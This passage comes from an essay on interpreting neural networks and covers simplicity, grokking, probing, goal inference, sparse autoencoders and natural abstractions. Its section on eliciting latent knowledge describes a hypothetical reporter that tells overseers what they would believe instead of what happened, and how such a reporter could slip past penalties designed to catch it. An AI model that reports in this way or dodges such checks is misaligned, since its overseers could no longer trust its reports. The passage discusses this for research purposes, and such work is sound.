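Language models offer a closer parallel. If a prompt contains several examples of a made-up word, a model can often work out whether the word applies to a new case without any change to its weights. Its evidence is then in the prompt, and it may rely on a concept it already had. Suppose all the examples are dogs with typical coats. We could test whether the model extends the word to shorn dogs or to furry rugs, and whether changing the dog direction changes its answer. If the model uses that direction to generalise, Williams's argument could begin to apply.

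We could similarly teach an image classifier a new label from a few pictures while keeping its existing weights fixed. We would still have to argue that this counts as the network's own reasoning.

Even then, we would need to know which generalisations the network's inputs support. If it receives only ordinary photographs from the same source, the hidden pattern may be as good a guide as ears or a tail. The inputs would then support generalisations about the pattern as well as about dogs, and Williams's argument would not favour *dog*.

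The answer changes if an attacker supplies some of the pictures, because the hidden pattern can then indicate the wrong animal while the visible shape of a dog remains reliable. Robust usefulness, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, is therefore close to projectability in an environment that contains attackers. Whether the hidden pattern is a serious rival to *dog* depends on whether we mean the pictures the network learned from or the pictures people will later give it.

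## Can simplicity select the right interpretation of a network?

The six standards of naturalness give different results for texture and hidden patterns, and most of them require facts about the world or about people. A more general proposal is that the right interpretation of a network is the shortest one that fits. Lewis's eligibility score already measured a kind of simplicity, but it relied on definitions in the language of physics that nobody can write down. Computer scientists instead measure simplicity by program length.

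### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. As DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues explain in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), a long row of ones has a very short program, which only needs to print a given number of ones. A random string has no pattern, so its program has to contain the whole string. No method can calculate this complexity for every string, but the combined size of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper limit, because together they reproduce the original.

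Counting bits also settles how to weigh simplicity against fit, which Lewis left vague. Under the minimum description length principle, we add the bits needed to state a model to the bits needed to state the data given the model, and choose the model with the lowest total. In the earlier example, speakers wrongly called pyrite "gold" in three of 100 sentences, and it takes about 17 bits to say which three. Adding "or pyrite seen in poor light" to the meaning of "gold" would therefore lower the total only if the addition took fewer than 17 bits. It would take more, because its definition had 65 extra connectives.

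The length of a program depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, a string's complexity in one differs from its complexity in the other by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This constant is the same for all strings, so it hardly matters for very long ones. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which their favourite interpretation is the single symbol "0".

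### Addition modulo 113

To add two numbers modulo 113, we add them as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 plus 20 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, or about 3,830 pairs.

A lookup table could supply all the training answers. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits to state, so the table takes about 26,100 bits, not counting the pairs themselves. In Python, the rule is "(a+b)%113", which takes 72 bits at 8 bits per character.

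A rule like Kripke's quaddition could agree with addition except that 7 and 20 make 5. If that pair is not in the training set, the rule fits the training answers perfectly. It can be written in Python as "5 if (a,b)==(7,20) else (a+b)%113", which takes 264 bits. But a language could have no plus sign and use "a#b" for this rule. Its speakers would have to write addition as "27 if (a,b)==(7,20) else a#b".

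| Description of the training answers | Bits in Python | Bits in the language with "#" |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | about 26,100 | about 26,100 |
| Addition modulo 113 | 72 | 224 |
| The same, except that 7 and 20 make 5 | 264 | 24 |

The table takes far more bits to describe than addition or quaddition in both languages. Addition and quaddition differ by only about 200 bits, and changing the language reverses which is shorter, just as starting from "grue" and "bleen" reversed which of green and grue had the simpler definition. Simplicity therefore gives strong grounds for rejecting memorisation but much weaker grounds for rejecting quaddition.

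For this network, we can answer Kripke's question without appealing to simplicity. His puzzle was about sums that a person never tries, but the network accepts only 12,769 pairs and we can run them all. Nanda and colleagues did this throughout training. The network soon got every training pair right while doing badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

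They then worked out how the trained network adds:

1. It represents each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. It does this on five circles at once. Adding 1 to a number moves it by 14/113 of a full turn on the first circle, and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others.
2. It uses trigonometric identities to combine the two positions on each circle into the position of their sum.
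3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, and adds up the scores from the five circles.

For 100 + 20, the answer 7 is at the right position on every circle, so its cosine is 1 on all five. If the circles count equally, its total is 5, while the total for 8 is about −2. Scores of this form account for 95% of the variance in the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while keeping only those five made it slightly better.

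In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs and didn't use these frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them more and more, even for pairs it had already memorised, but it still did badly on new pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only when training removed what was left of the memorised answers. So someone who studied only the network's behaviour at epoch 9,000 would have missed an addition mechanism that was almost complete.

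The training included weight decay, which constantly shrinks a network's weights, and without this or a similar pressure the networks did not generalise. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) explains the change as a competition between memorising and the rule. Memorising needs larger weights with each new training pair, whereas the weights the rule needs stay the same size. Above a critical amount of data, the rule therefore needs smaller weights than memorising does. The bit counts behave similarly, since a table of ten answers takes only 68 bits, slightly less than the rule. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, the theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when trained further on too little data.

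The critical amount isn't eleven pairs, though, and *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that it is lower for larger networks. What matters is how complex a solution is for the network, which Python doesn't measure. DeMoss and colleagues came closer to measuring this by removing detail that made little difference to the networks' performance and then compressing them. Complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation (pressure towards simpler weights), it stayed high and they never generalised.

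Even so, a short rule doesn't settle which mechanism a network uses or what its symbols represent. Other transformers add by a different method, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) calls the "Pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from the "Clock". We can also reinterpret every symbol as standing for 14 times its usual number, modulo 113. All the sums remain correct, because 14*a* + 14*b* = 14(*a* + *b*). The input gives each symbol a separate unit, in no order, so the only advantage of the usual reading is that *our* description of it is slightly shorter.

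### Do networks favour simple functions?

Most networks don't have a known rule to learn, but they may still tend towards simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that answer yes or no to each of the 128 possible strings of seven binary digits, which allows 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) different functions. They set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. They estimated each function's complexity by measuring how well its list of 128 answers could be compressed.

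Simple functions were far more common than chance would predict. In the standard setting, a function's probability was roughly proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is its complexity in bits, so each extra bit halved the probability. But the number of functions of complexity *K* grows as 2ᴷ, so overall the networks were about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one.

To test whether this bias matters for learning, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but that was no longer enough to offset the number of complex ones. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the strings and tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.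 They found a similar pattern for handwritten digits and small photographs, although those systems were too big for the full calculation.

This is good evidence that networks generalise partly because they favour simple functions, but much weaker evidence about what a particular direction in a trained network represents. Mingard and colleagues were trying to explain why networks generalise at all, and they think much of the recent progress in large models comes from other biases. The result also concerns functions from inputs to outputs, and the same function is compatible with many interpretations of what the network represents.

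A bias towards simplicity can count against interpreting a network as using a human category. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features that stop working in new settings. If dog-like texture is easier to compute than *dog*, the bias is a reason to expect that a classifier has learned the texture.

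### How probing came to count complexity

Researchers who train probes have to consider simplicity too, because a flexible enough probe may learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network. A probe that labels words by part of speech could learn that the activations for "walk" go with "verb" just by recognising the word, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, even if the network had no information about grammar.

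Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network never learned the random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have learned for itself which label goes with which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If one probe scores 97% on the real task and 70% on the control task, and another scores 98% and 93%, the first is slightly less accurate but much more selective (27 points against 5). For parts of speech, they found that linear probes were about as accurate as more complex ones and more selective.

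The check assumes that success on the control task comes only from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probing method scored 74% on random labels, which made it seem unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Voita and Titov replaced the two accuracies with a single number in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). If Alice and Bob both have a network's activations for 1,000 inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob a yes-or-no label for each, she needs 1,000 bits without a probe. In the "online" version of the method, Alice sends the labels in blocks, and both retrain a probe on the labels sent so far. If the probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits.

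Suppose that for one property, the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.95 after the first 100 labels. The remaining 900 labels take 0.074 bits each to encode, bringing the total to about 167 bits. For another property, the probe reaches the same level only after 600 labels, and the total is about 630 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first property is much easier to read from the network.

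These methods are still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses description length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to language models that reason step by step. The second paper's probes predict which internal states from the reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them into the model. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, on average by 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

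Description length helps show how accessible a property is, but it can't distinguish between contents that coincide on the data. For pictures taken before 2030, Alice would send Bob the same message for *dog* as for *dog before 2030, otherwise cat*.

### Goals and errors

A further difficulty with simplicity arises when we interpret what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function, which says how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. Let π be what the agent does in every possible situation. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit the agent when *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows π completely, so further observation can't help.

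Suppose Ann takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is for rain, except that on Mondays she leaves without it. At least five pairs fit her behaviour:

| Pair | What Ann wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To stay dry | Well, but she forgets on Mondays |
| Indifferent | Nothing | She does what she does, whatever she wants |
| Greedy | To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Anti-greedy | Not to do what she does | She always picks what she wants least |
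| Sensible pair, negated | To get wet | She pursues the opposite of what she wants, but forgets on Mondays |

We might hope that the sensible pair is the shortest. The argument against this has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits gives us Ann's behaviour when we apply the planner to the reward function. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for her behaviour with only a few extra bits.
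2. We can construct the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs from a program for her behaviour, again with only a few extra bits.
3. These three pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair of any kind.

If the sensible pair takes a million bits and the extra steps take 200, the indifferent pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits. The negated pair is also close in length, because it adds only two sign changes. In this twisted interpretation, a mistake about Ann's goals cancels a mistake about her planning, and a machine that relied on it to help her would try to get her wet.

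Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. It has to specify every human bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, so choosing a sensible pair involves many decisions that the behaviour doesn't settle.

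A strong reply to this conjecture is that if Ann's behaviour really does come from a wish to stay dry and a poor memory on Mondays, the sensible pair may be the shortest way to generate it. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain the sensible one. It does not matter that the sensible pair tells us more than the behaviour does. A short law of nature also tells us more than a list of events, since it covers events that never happened. Physics allows a degenerate split too, into empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

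This reply doesn't refute the theorem. Even if the sensible pair is the shortest, it is shorter by only a few bits, and another language could reverse the order, as with addition and its rival. Penalising slow programs doesn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that versions of the degenerate pairs run almost as fast as the behaviour itself.

An appendix to their paper considers looking inside the agent instead. Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If we could read her algorithm, we could see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from his behaviour, and whether she calls when that chance is high or low. But this works only if a variable labelled "chance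 of winning" really represents that chance. Access to a network's internals can therefore help separate goals from errors, provided that we already know what its variables represent.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an interpreter needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. This is close to Williams's view that an interpreter must appeal to substantive as well as structural rationality. Substantive rationality concerns what Ann has good reason to want, which is usually to stay dry rather than get wet.

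### Translating or imitating

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem with beliefs. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show if the system takes certain actions. We want to train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" We can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer.

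Two very different reporters could perform perfectly in training. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into our terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there. If the people who provide the training answers make mistakes, the simulator fits those answers better than the translator does, because it reproduces the mistakes.

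Simplicity may stop favouring the translator as the predictor becomes more detailed. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, while the translator only has to map each human concept to something in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues point out that the human model has a fixed length, but the translation may get longer as the predictor becomes more detailed. Suppose the simulator takes a million bits, and the translator takes 200,000 if the predictor represents solid objects. If the translation doubles in length when the predictor represents molecules instead, doubles again for atoms and doubles again for fields, it reaches 1.6 million bits and the simulator is simpler. Williams's Pythagorean worlds raised the same problem for Lewis.

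Penalising computation is more promising because the translator can reuse the predictor's inferences about what happened, while the simulator has to reason through the human model for every question. This difference may be too small to favour the translator if the training cases are easy for the human model, but Christiano and colleagues leave open whether harder cases could give the translator a lasting advantage.

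Other penalties have more obvious loopholes. A translator depends on the details of one predictor, so we might penalise reporters that would work equally well with many. A simulator could avoid this penalty by checking that it has the expected predictor and giving nonsensical answers otherwise. Another proposal, in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

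These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, and they admit that the example with layers of physics is unrealistic and could not continue forever. How simple a translation is also depends on the language we measure it in. Williams measured the simplicity of a public language in the terms of the speaker's own thought, and we could similarly measure a translation in the predictor's own variables. If one of them already tracks the diamond, the translation is short, however much physics lies beneath that variable. The counterexample works only if the predictor has no such variable. Christiano and colleagues think it possible that some of the reasoning in existing language models has no short explanation in human terms.

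## Do sparse autoencoders find a network's natural units?

Translating a network's states into human terms is easier if we first find the variables the network itself uses. Many researchers look for these variables with sparse autoencoders.

### More features than units

Sparse autoencoders are based on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a layer can represent more features, or properties of the input, than it has units, as long as each feature is rarely present (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

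Suppose a layer has two units and must record three features. The network can assign them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activations are 1 and 0. Reading them along each direction gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for the other two, so a later layer that turns negative numbers into 0 gets the right answer. If the first two features are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which is weaker but still usable. If all three are present, the directions cancel and both activations are 0, just as when no feature is present. Superposition would also explain why one unit can respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, since several features' directions can use the same unit.

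A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions without any labels. It is a small network with two steps. An encoder turns the activations **x** into a much longer list **z**, most of whose entries are zero, and a decoder multiplies each entry by a direction from a learned dictionary and adds up the results to get a reconstruction **x̂**. Researchers call the entries of **z** latents. Training minimises

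‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ*S*(**z**).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, such as the sum of the latents' activations, and λ sets its weight. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries.

### Sparsity as a kind of eligibility

This formula resembles Lewis's score for interpretations. Reconstruction error measures fit, the sparsity penalty ranks descriptions that fit equally well, and λ sets the relative weight of the two, which Lewis left vague.

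Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an example in which this choice goes wrong. A network represents three colours and three shapes, and every picture shows one coloured shape. Two dictionaries describe its activations perfectly:

| | One latent per colour and per shape | One latent per coloured shape |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 6 | 9 |
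| Active latents for a blue square | 2 ("blue" and "square") | 1 ("blue square") |

The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, although the network's own features are the three colours and three shapes. Minimising description length would favour these six features. If all combinations are equally common, specifying a picture takes about 3.2 bits with either dictionary, and the dictionary of six is shorter to state. The six are also more projectable. If the training pictures included no blue squares, the dictionary of colours and shapes could still describe one exactly, but the dictionary of combinations would have no latent for it.

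Lewis's score depends on how complicated the contents are, whereas the sparsity penalty only counts how many latents each input needs. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that description length might be a better target than sparsity, though they acknowledge that perhaps no such measure is good enough.

### "Starts with S", except for "short"

Larger dictionaries often replace a general latent with several specific ones, an effect researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a harmless case, in which one latent is active on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". They also found a related but more troublesome effect, which they call feature absorption.

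In an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B, one latent seems to detect words that start with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", which has its own latent. The direction of the "short" latent contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's does. But on the word "short", the "short" latent is about five times as active as the main latent usually is, so it supplies a similar amount of the letter information.

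Chanin and colleagues checked that the model uses this information. Switching off the "short" latent had a large effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty favors absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, a general feature is present in 25% of inputs, and a specific feature is present in 5%, always together with the general one. With one latent for each feature, an average of 0.30 latents are active per input. If the specific latent absorbs the general direction, and the general latent is inactive whenever the specific feature is present, the average falls to 0.25 and the reconstruction is still perfect. The toy autoencoder learned this solution. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder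 they tested, including hundreds that others had published.

They call such latents "gerrymandered", which also fits Lewis's sense of the word. *Starts with S and is not "short"* has a longer definition than *starts with S*, so it is less eligible, even though sparsity favours it.

The latent doesn't fire on "short" because of how the autoencoder divides up the activations. The network still represents the word's first letter and can output it, so it hasn't made a mistake like the one we attributed to speakers who called pyrite "gold".

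### Neither complete nor atomic

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units have no smaller parts. They tested completeness by adding latents from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. An added latent that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller autoencoder missed, while one that worsens it duplicates some information the smaller autoencoder already had.

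They applied this method to autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". On inputs that activated it, the smaller autoencoder's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. They found new latents each time they doubled the dictionary, up to 12,288 latents.

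They tested whether latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the first one's 49,152 dictionary directions. It described each direction with about four "meta-latents" on average. For example, the meta-latents for the Albert Einstein latent included science, famous people, German and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

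This is good evidence that many latents are compounds. It doesn't show that the meta-latents are the true atoms, because they explain only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the second autoencoder is also trained to favour sparse descriptions.

### The same data, a different seed

Even with a fixed dictionary size, the latents a sparse autoencoder learns depend on the random seed used to start training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and paired the latents of the resulting autoencoders as closely as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less).

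By this standard, two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents. Two for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the other eight. More training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

A more detailed study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), makes this look less arbitrary. It used 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. With a looser test that compared only decoder directions, 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Switching off a number of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones.

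Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 80 features each had their own direction and another 20 shared a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane, but divided it differently from run to run, so latents for those 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The earlier network had the same ambiguity, since we could describe it as storing either *a* and *b* or *a* + *b* and *b*.

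Some methods make autoencoders more stable:

- An older design that penalises total activity had almost no unstable latents in the GPT-2 experiment (0.3%). However, it explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK at similar sparsity.
- Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from many runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and trained a new autoencoder briefly from there. It had few unstable latents and reconstructed the activations almost as well as usual, but the method requires training several autoencoders first.
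- *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction. Separately trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B then agreed significantly more, for both TopK and the older design.

"Archetypal" autoencoders build their directions from typical data points. The greater stability their inventors reported was an artefact of how the runs were initialised. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that all the runs started from the same dictionary, so they agreed perfectly before any training. With random starting points, the archetypal dictionaries ended up about twice as far apart as ordinary ones (0.35 against 0.17 on a measure where 0 is perfect agreement).

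When runs with different seeds agree, the result is less likely to be an accident of the seed, but it may still reflect a bias that all the runs share. If the sparsity penalty favors a latent for *starts with S, except "short"* in every run, that latent may be stable across runs. Brzozowski and Chung's point about shared starting dictionaries therefore applies more widely, since a shared objective can also produce agreement that has little to do with the network.

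### Each design assumes a geometry

The encoder's design also limits which concepts it can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that a latent in the older design is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. TopK separates concepts by angle and allows the same number of active latents for every input, so it suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

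They tested this on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. Their score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. The older design scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but never more than 0.5 on a cluster that a flat boundary couldn't separate. In another test, on clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

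Hindupur and colleagues then built an autoencoder, SpaDE, that measures each input's distance from a set of prototypes, much as in Gärdenfors's theory of concepts. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. They don't claim SpaDE is the best design in general, because it assumes that distance separates concepts and sometimes splits one concept into several.

Other researchers have stopped requiring that each concept have a single direction. Days of the week seem to form a circle in some language models, and a circle needs at least two dimensions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tests a design whose units are blocks of several directions. In ten runs on the same data, a single block almost always captured each line segment, sphere, helix and doughnut shape, but the results for other shapes varied with the random seed. Designs like these could remove some of the ambiguity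 that Gerasimov and colleagues found, because different runs can recover the same plane without recovering the same pair of axes within it.

Choosing a design therefore means deciding in advance what shape a concept may have, just as Gärdenfors's criterion requires natural concepts to be convex. The usual tests may not be sensitive enough to show which design works best. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared four variants of one design, with three seeds each. On two common tests, the choice of variant accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. The rest came from the seed and the stage of training.

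### How latents get their labels

Even a perfectly stable latent would only be a vehicle, and we would still have to work out what it represents. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually automate this by giving a language model the texts on which a latent is most active and asking what the texts have in common. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey these methods in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* and note that the resulting labels are often too broad or generic, and that they change with the wording of the prompt.

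The procedure also favours familiar concepts. Many descriptions fit a short list of examples, and a language model will tend to choose one that people commonly use. In effect, this measures eligibility in English, so a latent that tracks something we have no word for will probably be labelled as the nearest thing we can name.

There are three common ways to score a label:

1. In simulation, a second language model reads the label and predicts how active the latent will be on each word. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.
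2. In detection, the second model has to say which of several texts activate the latent.
3. In "fuzzing", some words in the texts have marks around them, and the model has to say whether the marks are on the words that activate the latent.

Scores can be low even for the strongest patterns. Feldhus and Kopf report that when OpenAI researchers labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023, only about 1,000 labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

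A label can also score highly while missing most of what a latent does. Suppose that in a text of 1,000 words, a latent has an activation of 10 on ten words about dogs, 1 on ninety words about rugs, and 0 on the rest. The strongest examples are all about dogs, so the label will be "dogs". A simulator that predicts 10 for the dog words and 0 for everything else has a correlation of 0.96 with the real activations, although 90% of the words that activate the latent are about rugs. Simulators also typically use a scale from 0 to 10, and rounding to whole numbers on that scale would turn the weakest activations into zeros.

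Detection would reveal the rugs if the researchers drew their test cases at random from everything that activates the latent. But it gives the faintest activation the same weight as the strongest, and it can easily miss absorption, because a random sample of texts that leave the "starts with S" latent inactive will rarely include "short". All three scores also depend only on what activates a latent, so they don't show whether the weak activations affect the network's output. We would need to know that before deciding whether *dogs* is a reasonable label.

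### Good labels for untrained networks

Labels can fit well even if the autoencoder has not found concepts that the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers. They then trained autoencoders on these models, had a language model label a sample of the latents, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

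In many settings the scores were similar to those for the trained models, especially larger ones. The method does not always produce high scores, since they were close to chance in a control where each word received new random numbers every time it occurred. Heap and colleagues suggest that language itself is sparse, because most words and topics are rare, and that random weights preserve or even strengthen this sparsity.

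Latents in the random models tended to be active on only one or a few words, whereas those in the later layers of trained models were active on a wider variety. So the result shows that a good label is weak evidence of a learned concept, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. Stability across seeds was a better test in the study by Gerasimov and colleagues, where the share of stable latents fell sharply when they used a random version of GPT-2.

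A good label also doesn't show that a latent would reappear in an autoencoder trained with a different seed. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's study had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a detection score of 0.87. Its matched latent in the other autoencoder pointed in an almost unrelated direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.10.

### Useful without being unique

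Many of these researchers still defend sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activations, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour or achieve practical goals with it, and neither ability requires a unique set of units.

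In the coloured shapes example, the two dictionaries are equally useful for some purposes but not for others. We can steer a network by changing its activations along a chosen direction. To make it treat a blue square as a red one, we can replace "blue" with "red" in the first dictionary, or "blue square" with "red square" in the second. Both replacements make exactly the same change to the activations. But to remove blue from all pictures, we need to switch off only one latent in the first dictionary, while in the second we would have to switch off three, and the shapes would disappear as well.

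There is some evidence that conclusions about a network can hold when the units used to describe it change. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations. Dictionaries trained from different seeds had little in common, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 between matched directions. But the paper's measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable when the researchers retrained the physics networks themselves.

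The practical usefulness of autoencoders varies. Sharkey and colleagues describe a latent that classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical more accurately than a benchmark's official labels. They also report that autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one. When researchers at OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. For a concept that researchers can already name, a probe is often better. None of the Gemma autoencoders that Chanin and colleagues tested identified first letters as well as a linear probe.

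The practical defence works best when we can check the result, for example by steering the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes as expected. It is much weaker for one of the original hopes for these tools, which was to list all of a model's features and so show, for instance, that it will never lie. A dictionary may lack a latent for deception because the model has no such concept, but also because the dictionary is too small, its training texts were unsuitable, or other latents absorbed the concept.

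## What does the natural abstractions hypothesis add to reference magnetism?

Sparse autoencoders look for a network's concepts in its activations. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, starts instead from the world the network learns about. The natural abstractions hypothesis is the claim that the world has low-dimensional summaries which many kinds of learner, humans included, come to use as concepts. It has three parts:

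- **Abstractability.** A short summary of one part of the world contains nearly everything that helps to predict distant parts. A mouse that is running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading, but not how each of its hairs is moving.
- **Human compatibility.** These summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** A wide variety of learners come to use the same summaries.

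Any of these could be true without the others. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth describes abstraction as mostly a matter of how the world is structured. It is a further, nontrivial claim that a learner's internal organisation comes to reflect this structure. Advanced AI systems might also converge on one set of concepts while people use another.

Some everyday evidence supports the hypothesis. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among all the sets of things that fit those examples. They must favour a small number of candidates before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use this argument in *Natural Latents* and then ask when two learners' concepts are guaranteed to correspond.

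### Two runs of coin flips

A latent variable, or latent for short, is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without being one of them. (The latents of a sparse autoencoder are a special case.) Wentworth and Lorell divide the observations into parts, such as two distant regions of a gas, and call a latent natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know the latent, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
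- **Redundancy.** Each part is enough by itself to work out the latent.

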